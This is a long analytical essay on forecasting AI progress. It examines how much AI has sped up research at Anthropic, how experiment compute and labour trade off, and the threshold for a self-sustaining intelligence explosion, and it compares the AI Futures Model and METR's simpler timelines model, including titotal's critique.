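Tadepalli's review largely supported METR's findings, but he later changed his mind about the cause. METR ruled out training compute, but he thinks it did not rule out experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, a company with twice the experiment compute predicted by its past trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps its researchers no more than before.

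Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably did increase its experiment compute. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip becomes more useful to them, so a company whose staff sped up would be foolish not to give them more chips. He expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

The size of the increase is open to question. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year. If experiment compute follows that trend, reaching twice the trend level after one year would require sixfold growth. Anthropic could have taken some of the chips from other uses, but final training runs probably use too little of a company's research compute to free up enough of them.

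Even if Tadepalli is right about the chips, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between chips and AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, you could fairly count the result as an effect of AI. A forecaster still needs to separate the two, because AI can keep improving when there are no more chips to buy. A record of Anthropic's experiment compute before and after October 2025 would largely settle the matter. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that companies could track the distribution of their compute relatively easily.

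#### What researchers would give up

Cotra cited the Slack polls to support an estimated uplift of about ten. Tadepalli also used them, and showed that an uplift of seven could account for much of the acceleration. He then worked out what that uplift would mean if Anthropic had to choose between its AI and its other resources.

Suppose AI multiplies labour by *u*, and the company keeps only a fraction *c* of its experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it breaks even when

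u^0.55 × c^0.45 = 1

With *u* = 7, *c* is about 0.09, so the company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its AI. Tadepalli's figures also fit a rule that an uplift of *u* is worth *u*² times as many researchers. By that rule, the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, keeping about one in 49, than give up AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both statements.

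Nobody has published their answer, but OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Both answers imply an uplift, u, of about 1.3. Keeping 70% of the compute gives u = 0.7^(−0.45/0.55), or about 1.34, and keeping 60% of the staff gives u = 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.29.

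The next table shows the trade-offs for other uplifts and the overall pace of progress each would produce. Its figures use Greenblatt's assumption that software accounts for two-thirds of progress, and they don't account for the ideas that researchers have already used up.

| Labour uplift | Compute worth giving up | Staff worth giving up | Pace of progress | Pace with experiment compute at twice its trend |
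|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 27% | 41% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 57% | 75% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 82% | 94% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 91% | 98% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 95% | 99% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Even with twice the usual experiment compute, an uplift of 1.3 can't double the pace of progress. That would take an uplift of about 3, or about 5.3 with experiment compute on trend. If OpenAI's answers are accurate and apply to Anthropic too, then either something else caused most of the acceleration or the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks. An uplift of 1.3 with twice the usual experiment compute would make progress 1.4 times as fast, which is what METR found when it included every developer's models.

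The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's question was about the gain over GPT-5.2, while the polls at Anthropic seem to have been about the gain over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already doubled researchers' speed, an extra factor of 1.3 would bring the total to 2.6, still far from seven. To reach seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have to be worth a factor of more than five, but respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI at only about two in March 2026.

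A baseline from late 2025 is fairly suitable for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025, because the explanation depends on how much *more* AI helps now than it did before. The baseline may be slightly too late, since OpenAI's question misses part of the gain if the models of November and December 2025 were already much better than those of the summer. METR's trial, which also compared a newer model with an older one, found a 1.8x speed-up. A researcher who gained that much in all their work should be willing to give up about half of the team's compute.

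The calculation also assumes that labour can make up for lost experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, researchers would be reluctant to give up compute even if AI helped them greatly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, no uplift would justify giving up more than half of the compute, and an answer of 30% would imply an uplift of 1.75 instead of 1.34. The question about staff avoids this problem because it compares one kind of labour with another, but it depends on how much more a larger team gets done. Even if ten people got ten times as much done as one, giving up 40% of the staff would imply an uplift of only 1.7.

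I would still not treat 1.3 as a measurement of Anthropic.

These answers come from OpenAI, not Anthropic, and researchers may find it as hard to imagine working with a third less compute as to put a multiple on their own speed. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than OpenAI's answers imply. But two trade-off questions that agree are better evidence than an emoji poll, and they make a sevenfold or greater uplift hard to believe. The most useful next step would be for Anthropic to ask its own staff the same questions, with "no AI" and a mid-2025 model as the alternatives.

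#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 is not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. OpenAI's code output has grown about as much as Anthropic's. OpenAI's number of experiments has stayed flat, which is harder to reconcile with a doubling, but Anthropic might show the same pattern if it published that figure.

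Tadepalli makes a related argument that help from internal models is not now decisive. If it were, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had better internal models. Instead, Google's new Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did very well on benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and Tadepalli had also ruled it out as a contender, on the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic would use their internal models to pull further ahead.

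But catching up is usually easier than leading, and Google may have made up for weaker models with more chips. The earlier gap may also have looked larger than it was, because six months before, Tadepalli compared Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line of models, with its rivals' Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. As Tadepalli acknowledges, public releases also don't show how far apart the companies' internal models are. Google's recovery counts against the idea that the leader's advantage must keep growing, but it is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

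## When faster research feeds on itself

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, as METR suspects, the effect on forecast dates depends on how that pace changes from here. It might stay at double, rise for a while and then level off, or keep rising because each better model speeds up the research behind the next one.

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. At a constant double pace, the wait is two years. Now let the pace start at double and double again with each further year's worth of old-pace progress:

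1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16 of a year

The wait falls to just over 11 months. If the speed-up fades instead, the pace might rise from 2 to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, with each rise half the last, so that it never reaches 4. The wait is then about 17 months. These figures are illustrative, but the two cases already differ by about six months.

| Progress still needed, at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 | Pace levels off below 4 | Pace keeps doubling |
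|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 years | 24 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 10 years | 60 months | 35 months | 12 months |

The columns are identical for the first year's worth of progress, so a forecaster who knows only that the pace is now two can't tell which column to use. In the last column, every milestone is at most a year away, however much progress it needs. Cotra calls superintelligence within a year the "naive extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds.

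### The loop and its threshold

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort (which also depends on experiment compute), and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can exist but be too weak to keep progress accelerating if each cycle yields less than the one before.

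In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how much labour the loop could eventually provide. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, though the true number could be ten times smaller or larger. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher will cost no more to run than today's models.

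Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues describe a less demanding condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps progress speeding up without more human staff or compute. A software-driven explosion would have to meet this condition first.

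Suppose AI already does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are gone, so further progress takes more work. A company can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once, for example. The usual model is

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

where A is software efficiency and E is now all research effort, not just experiments. As before, λ sets how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, effort must grow by a factor of 2^(β ÷ λ) just to keep the growth rate steady. Researchers call λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or r.

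If r is 0.7, research effort must grow 2.7 times after each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady. The doubling provides only twice the effort, so progress slows. If r is 1.4, effort needs to grow only 1.6 times, so the next doubling comes sooner. The threshold is r = 1, where each doubling provides just enough effort for the next to take the same time.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below one, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. At the average central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. For that to happen, r would have to stay high until software was about 360 times as efficient as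 at the start.

The 17-month figure also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Other versions of this model don't let λ exceed 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

### How strong the loop is now

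People still do much of the research, so the current feedback loop is weaker than the fully automated one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At that rate, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each point raised research productivity by about 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9%, though rising, based on speed-ups that companies had reported.

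They published this in September, before METR's assessment, but the assessment doesn't clearly raise the figure above 15%. Anthropic's models gained 29 points in one year on the company's own, similar index. Even if the whole 12-fold uplift in the staff polls had come in that year, uplift would have grown by only about 9% per point.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 9%. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it falls to about 7%. The loop could therefore be well short of the threshold or already past it, depending on a growth rate that outsiders can't measure well.

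Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. This model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute. In the simpler models, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a great one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

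In this model, an explosion requires fast progress in both capability and efficiency. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks, the work that only people can do limits overall progress. If AI can do more tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed one for an explosion. When he varies the inputs within their uncertainty, an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and 85% in the fifth where it grows fastest.

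The 49% is a conditional forecast too. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the chips needed for experiments and training, so his figure doesn't account for the most common objection to an intelligence explosion.

### When experiments run short

A million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than a fixed supply of chips could test, unless they designed experiments more carefully or learned more from small ones.

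In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out how this changes the threshold. The table applies their conditions to the average values of λ and β above. As before, σ measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, and a is labour's exponent in the Cobb-Douglas case.

| How well labour replaces experiments | Condition for an explosion | Result with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
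|---|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | λ > β | Progress accelerates |
| Partly (σ = 1) | a × λ > β | Progress accelerates only if a is above 0.72 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β < 0 | Progress eventually slows |

The middle row shows that limited compute can prevent an explosion even when more labour always helps. Greenblatt's best guess for a is 0.55, and even his high value of 0.7 falls just short. The comparison is rough because the estimates of λ and β come from years when researchers' compute was growing too. In the last row, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

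Their two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of the line. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to salaries, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each experiment at that scale had become more expensive.

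Neither estimate is conclusive, because the data cover four companies and 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that because this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split at OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

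### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even with enough chips for experiments, researchers might run out of improvements that work at a fixed training scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research on how much algorithms improved between 2017 and 2025. Given the actual growth in training compute, their efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. With training compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

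The Chinchilla rule, a better way of balancing a model's size against its training data, shows how this can happen. It saves almost no compute in a training run of 10^20 operations, but it cuts the compute needed for the largest runs at least tenfold. A company that had never scaled up would have had little reason to adopt it.

If fixing compute slowed future software progress by the same proportion, the first doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation would take a little over eight months instead of 4.5. Progress would become ten times as fast after about 32 months instead of 17, even with r unchanged. They add that r may also be lower, because existing estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

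These figures cover pretraining, and nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce the successes. But larger training runs may also make possible kinds of improvement that nobody could have found before. If an explosion began after several more years of growth in compute, there might therefore be more improvements left to find than past progress suggests.

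### How a speed-up can fade

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. Progress looks explosive for a while, but total efficiency can at most double unless AI starts improving the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think it likely.

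*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, computing speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

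Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero, however large the gain per trip. If each trip takes at least a month, at most 12 fit in a year, and 12 finite gains never add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this result offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the next few years.

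A minimum time for each advance can still push back nearer dates. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In the example at the start of this section, the third and fourth years' worth of progress took about six weeks and three weeks. If each required its own three-month training run, the total would be 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 months instead of 11. A company could avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, or by making a larger advance with each run.

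Davidson has also tried to estimate how far an explosion would get before hitting such limits. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, his best guess in March 2025 was that three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and possibly as many as ten years' worth. If progress averaged three times the old pace, a milestone four years away would take 16 months, close to the fading case in the first table.

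### What the Anthropic evidence changes

Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He changed his view most about the first stage, in which gains in capability increase research labour. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of points on the capabilities index. He would have expected such a large increase in research labour to require a much bigger gain.

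That conclusion depends on the increase being real, and the trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers reported suggest a much smaller one. But the acceleration would still need an explanation. Davidson points out that if AI labour didn't cause it, then either research effort produces more progress than people thought, which strengthens the third stage, or Anthropic added other inputs, such as staff or experiment compute.

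Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, from labour to total effort. On 12 November he wrote that the evidence ruled out strong versions of the compute objection. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme version, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. The evidence also doesn't settle whether much of software progress depends on larger training runs. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

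Even Davidson's argument against the extreme version has a gap. It relies on METR's finding that *training* compute hadn't grown faster than before, but the objection is mainly about *experiment* compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. In that case, Anthropic's researchers may have sped up partly because they had more chips, and the finding is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped.

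Davidson concludes that the question "could still go either way". But forecast dates can move even if the loop doesn't cross the threshold. In his 12 November version, he expected fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even without self-sustaining acceleration.

### From AI research to other fields

An explosion in AI research would bring a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also has to outdo experts in medicine, law, management and nearly everything else. Tadepalli challenges the AI Futures Model's assumption that getting from SAR to TED-AI is just another milestone of AI research, which anything that speeds up AI research would bring closer. If getting there also takes data that AI companies don't have, faster AI research may not help much.

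Chan and colleagues explain why AI research may be an unusually easy field for AI to master. An AI agent can change code, run it, quickly see whether the change worked, and learn from the result. In biology, feedback may be slower, less reliable and more expensive. They also expect internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

The feedback loop depends only on the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that affect the rest of the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems but cannot run a company.

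On the other hand, a SAR might invent ways to learn from much less data, or to produce useful data artificially. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress on narrow tasks could eventually extend to tasks that are harder to check. A SAR also needs good research taste, which is itself hard to check, so an AI that had learned it might learn other kinds of expert judgment more easily. Tadepalli considers a bottleneck outside AI research generally plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. He is more confident that METR's findings give nobody a reason to change their mind about this step, because METR studied only AI research.

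The effect on dates could be large. Suppose SAR was the milestone that took 11 months in the fastest case, and that TED-AI also needs two years of data from hospitals, laboratories and offices. If companies start collecting the data now, TED-AI arrives after 24 months. If they can't start until a SAR shows them what to collect, it arrives after 35 months. Doubling the speed of AI research again would bring SAR forward by nearly six months, but TED-AI would still take 24 months if data collection started now.

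## Models that combine the two drivers

Better AI speeds up research, faster research produces better AI, and the supply of chips affects both. Forecasters who model all of this usually write a simulation. It starts from today's conditions, calculates how much research gets done in a short period, improves the AI accordingly, and repeats the calculation with the better AI until the AI reaches the milestone.

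One run of the model gives one date. To get a distribution, the forecaster gives each uncertain number a range of plausible values, and the program draws a new value from every range before each run. If 3,000 runs out of 10,000 reach the milestone before 2029, the model gives a 30% probability of reaching it by then. The spread of dates reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the numbers, but not the chance that the equations are wrong.

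Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE combined growing compute with AI that automates research. Both used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training general AI would need. Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses METR's time horizons instead of brain comparisons.

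### How the AI Futures Model works

The model measures AI progress in effective compute. It converts METR's trend from calendar time to this scale, so that a doubling of the horizon requires a certain amount of effective compute instead of a certain number of months. The forecaster then chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and the converted trend gives the effective compute required to reach it. Slower growth in compute delays the date when that level is reached, and faster research brings it forward.

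In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do before AC rises along an S-shaped curve. The forecaster's estimate of how much AI helps programmers today fixes one point on the curve, and the AC requirement fixes another, where AI can do every task. Having 100 times as many programmers helps about as much as making the existing ones ten times as fast.

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The rest of the loop is

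research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

where β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and the cycle starts again.

After AC, better coding matters less and less because the company still has limited chips for experiments. Progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) then depends mainly on research taste. In the model, AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so average taste rises slowly at first, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

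Taste can also drive an intelligence explosion in the model if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, this happened in 38% of runs. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. Growth in compute could still lead to superintelligence in such a run, but more slowly.

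The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The table includes both kinds.

| Input | Data | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements | Whether later doublings get easier |
| Horizon needed for AC | None | Lifland's median was about 125 years of human work |
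| AI's present help with coding | Trials and staff surveys, which disagree | A single figure for today |
| Value of excellent research taste | A survey with 12 responses | The best researchers get 3.7 times as much from an experiment as a typical one |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other skills | Whether taste will follow the same pattern |
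| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | None | A 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the normal speed |

The last row again reflects the problem of scarce experiments. At the low end of that interval, perfect coding AI would only double the speed of research.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his December median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model doesn't simulate. The published distribution includes this adjustment.

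### Why its dates were later than those of AI 2027

The group built an earlier model for the AI 2027 scenario. Its main milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat harder to reach than AC because it must also be much faster and cheaper than human programmers. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if all doublings took the same time. The new model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, three to five years later than the old model.

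The group's rough breakdown of the five-year difference is:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller contribution from AI before the milestone | 2 years later |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| New parameter values, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year later |

The first two rows concern how AI's help turns into progress, and together they account for about three of the five years. The AI Futures Project says the improvements in modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

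Part of the two years in the first row comes from diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of software research would keep software improving twice as fast forever. In the new model, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

The rest comes from how much AI speeds up research along the way. In the old model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the superhuman coder. The code interpolated geometrically between these multipliers, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI, which is the multiplier minus one. The gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so its halfway value is √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87, which gives a multiplier of about 1.9. The mistake gave AI a large effect on research years before it could do all the coding. Even the intended method was more optimistic than the new model.

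### titotal's criticism and the reply

This mistake came to light because of a long critique published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as "titotal". titotal ran the old model backwards and found that it put AI's research multiplier for 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. One of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024.

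The authors agreed that this was a bug, paid titotal $500, and calculated that fixing it would delay the median by nine months. A second critic, Peter Johnson, found other problems. With all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's other main target was the curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The starting horizon has no effect on when such a curve reaches infinity, so you could start with a nanosecond and still get there before 2030. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a reasonable defence of the curve. It also means that the two settings have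 to change together, and the model let people change one without the other.

The authors decided they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than their original 45% weight, for the reasons described earlier.

But the data don't determine how steep the curve is. titotal fitted two formulas, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell the fits apart. One formula reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed that many different curves fit the past data.

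They disagreed about what people should do with such a model. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast, and that a rough model is better than intuition alone. They argued that someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is already guessing when AI might do a lawyer's job.

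Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but the corrections show how much weight a single date can bear.

When the median moved by more than two years, people who had planned around August 2027 had reason to change their plans, but there was no reason to drop the view, drawn from the old model, that superhuman coders might arrive within a few years.

### METR's model with eight parameters

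In February 2026, Thomas Kwa tested how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity mattered by building a smaller version in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the original. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and treats all AI research as a single set of tasks. Its main equation is

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

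L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute help.

People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, everyone can concentrate on the other half, and the company gets as much done as if it had twice the staff. At 90% automation, it gets as much done as if it had 10 times the staff, and at 99%, 100 times. The fraction of tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%.

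Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median run passes 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

METR describes three of the assumptions as deliberately conservative: AI never automates everything, growth in time horizons never becomes faster than exponential, and progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. Another assumption, that extra labour can always compensate for scarce compute, has the opposite effect.

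With every parameter at the middle of its range, a rough calculation with the model puts 99% automation in early 2033. If AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level, that date would be only about nine months later. The feedback from AI has a small effect because α's midpoint is only about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour multiplies the rate of software progress by only about 2.6. Most of the progress in this model comes from more compute and the software research it makes possible.

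That explains why the exact split between labour and compute hardly changes the date. The two settings that matter most are β and how much better AI has to get before it can automate more tasks. Changing only the second setting delays the median past 2036 only if software has to become more than 37 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Changing only β to 0.9, close to the top of its range, gives a median of 2034.

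Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought Kwa's simulation gave an implausibly high probability of reaching 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's results. The two models' similar dates support each other less than they would if the models were independent, because Kwa took much of his model's structure and some of its assumptions from the AI Futures Model.

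#### One setting, 21 years

Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Model was that it depends on the doubling difficulty growth factor, a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR found that changing this factor could move the forecast date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is large because going from a horizon of a few hours to 125 working years takes about 16 doublings. The shrinkage matters less if the present trend is fast. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, removing the shrinkage moved AC from 2029 to 2034. Also using a four-month doubling time, which is close to the recent trend, brought it back to 2030.

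Kwa suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to pin this factor down, and thought that even rough estimates of how much AI helps researchers would narrow the dates more. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, continuing along the same S-shaped curve at the same pace would take it to 95% in about four more years, which would make 2049 unlikely. The developer who questioned the model's confidence was sceptical of this too, because there was so little evidence of how much AI was helping or what curve its help would follow. But they agreed that measurements of uplift might become the better guide by the end of 2026.

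### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues adopted a version of this idea. They kept time horizons in the AI Futures Model but added two other ways of estimating when AC arrives. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

The inputs to the simplest version are today's uplift, the uplift that corresponds to AC, and a doubling time. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles the gain from AI, and so does going from 2 to 3.

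time to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. In the table, one estimate changes at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Date of AC |
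|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

The requirement for AC affects the forecast date much less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies, adds only four months. Today's uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from the METR trial that lost many of its keenest AI users, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey in April.

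The doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. They argue that employees' overestimates don't necessarily distort the result unless the bias has been growing. That holds if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. But people may exaggerate more as they hand over more of their work, which would make the estimated doubling time too short. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

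The revenue method links the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and how much it charges them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and the forecasters expected that to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold.

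All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive because the methods share the same projections of compute and staff, and the same people chose the parameters for each. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced the choices. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

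The dates still depended heavily on the forecaster. After the three authors adjusted the model's results by hand, their median dates for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They said these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear whether earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down.

### How to avoid counting AI's help twice

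Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months while AI made progress 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Without AI, each doubling would have taken 3.6 × 1.5 = 5.4 months. If AI later makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, the doubling time falls to 5.4 ÷ 2 = 2.7 months. Dividing the measured 3.6 months by two wrongly gives 1.8 months because it counts the earlier speedup twice.

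The correct calculation is

new doubling time = measured doubling time × (speed-up during measurement ÷ later speed-up)

The table applies this to the wait for a horizon of one working year, starting from 27 hours.

| Calculation | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays the same | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| AI's help rises from 1.5 to 2 | 2.7 months | 17 months |
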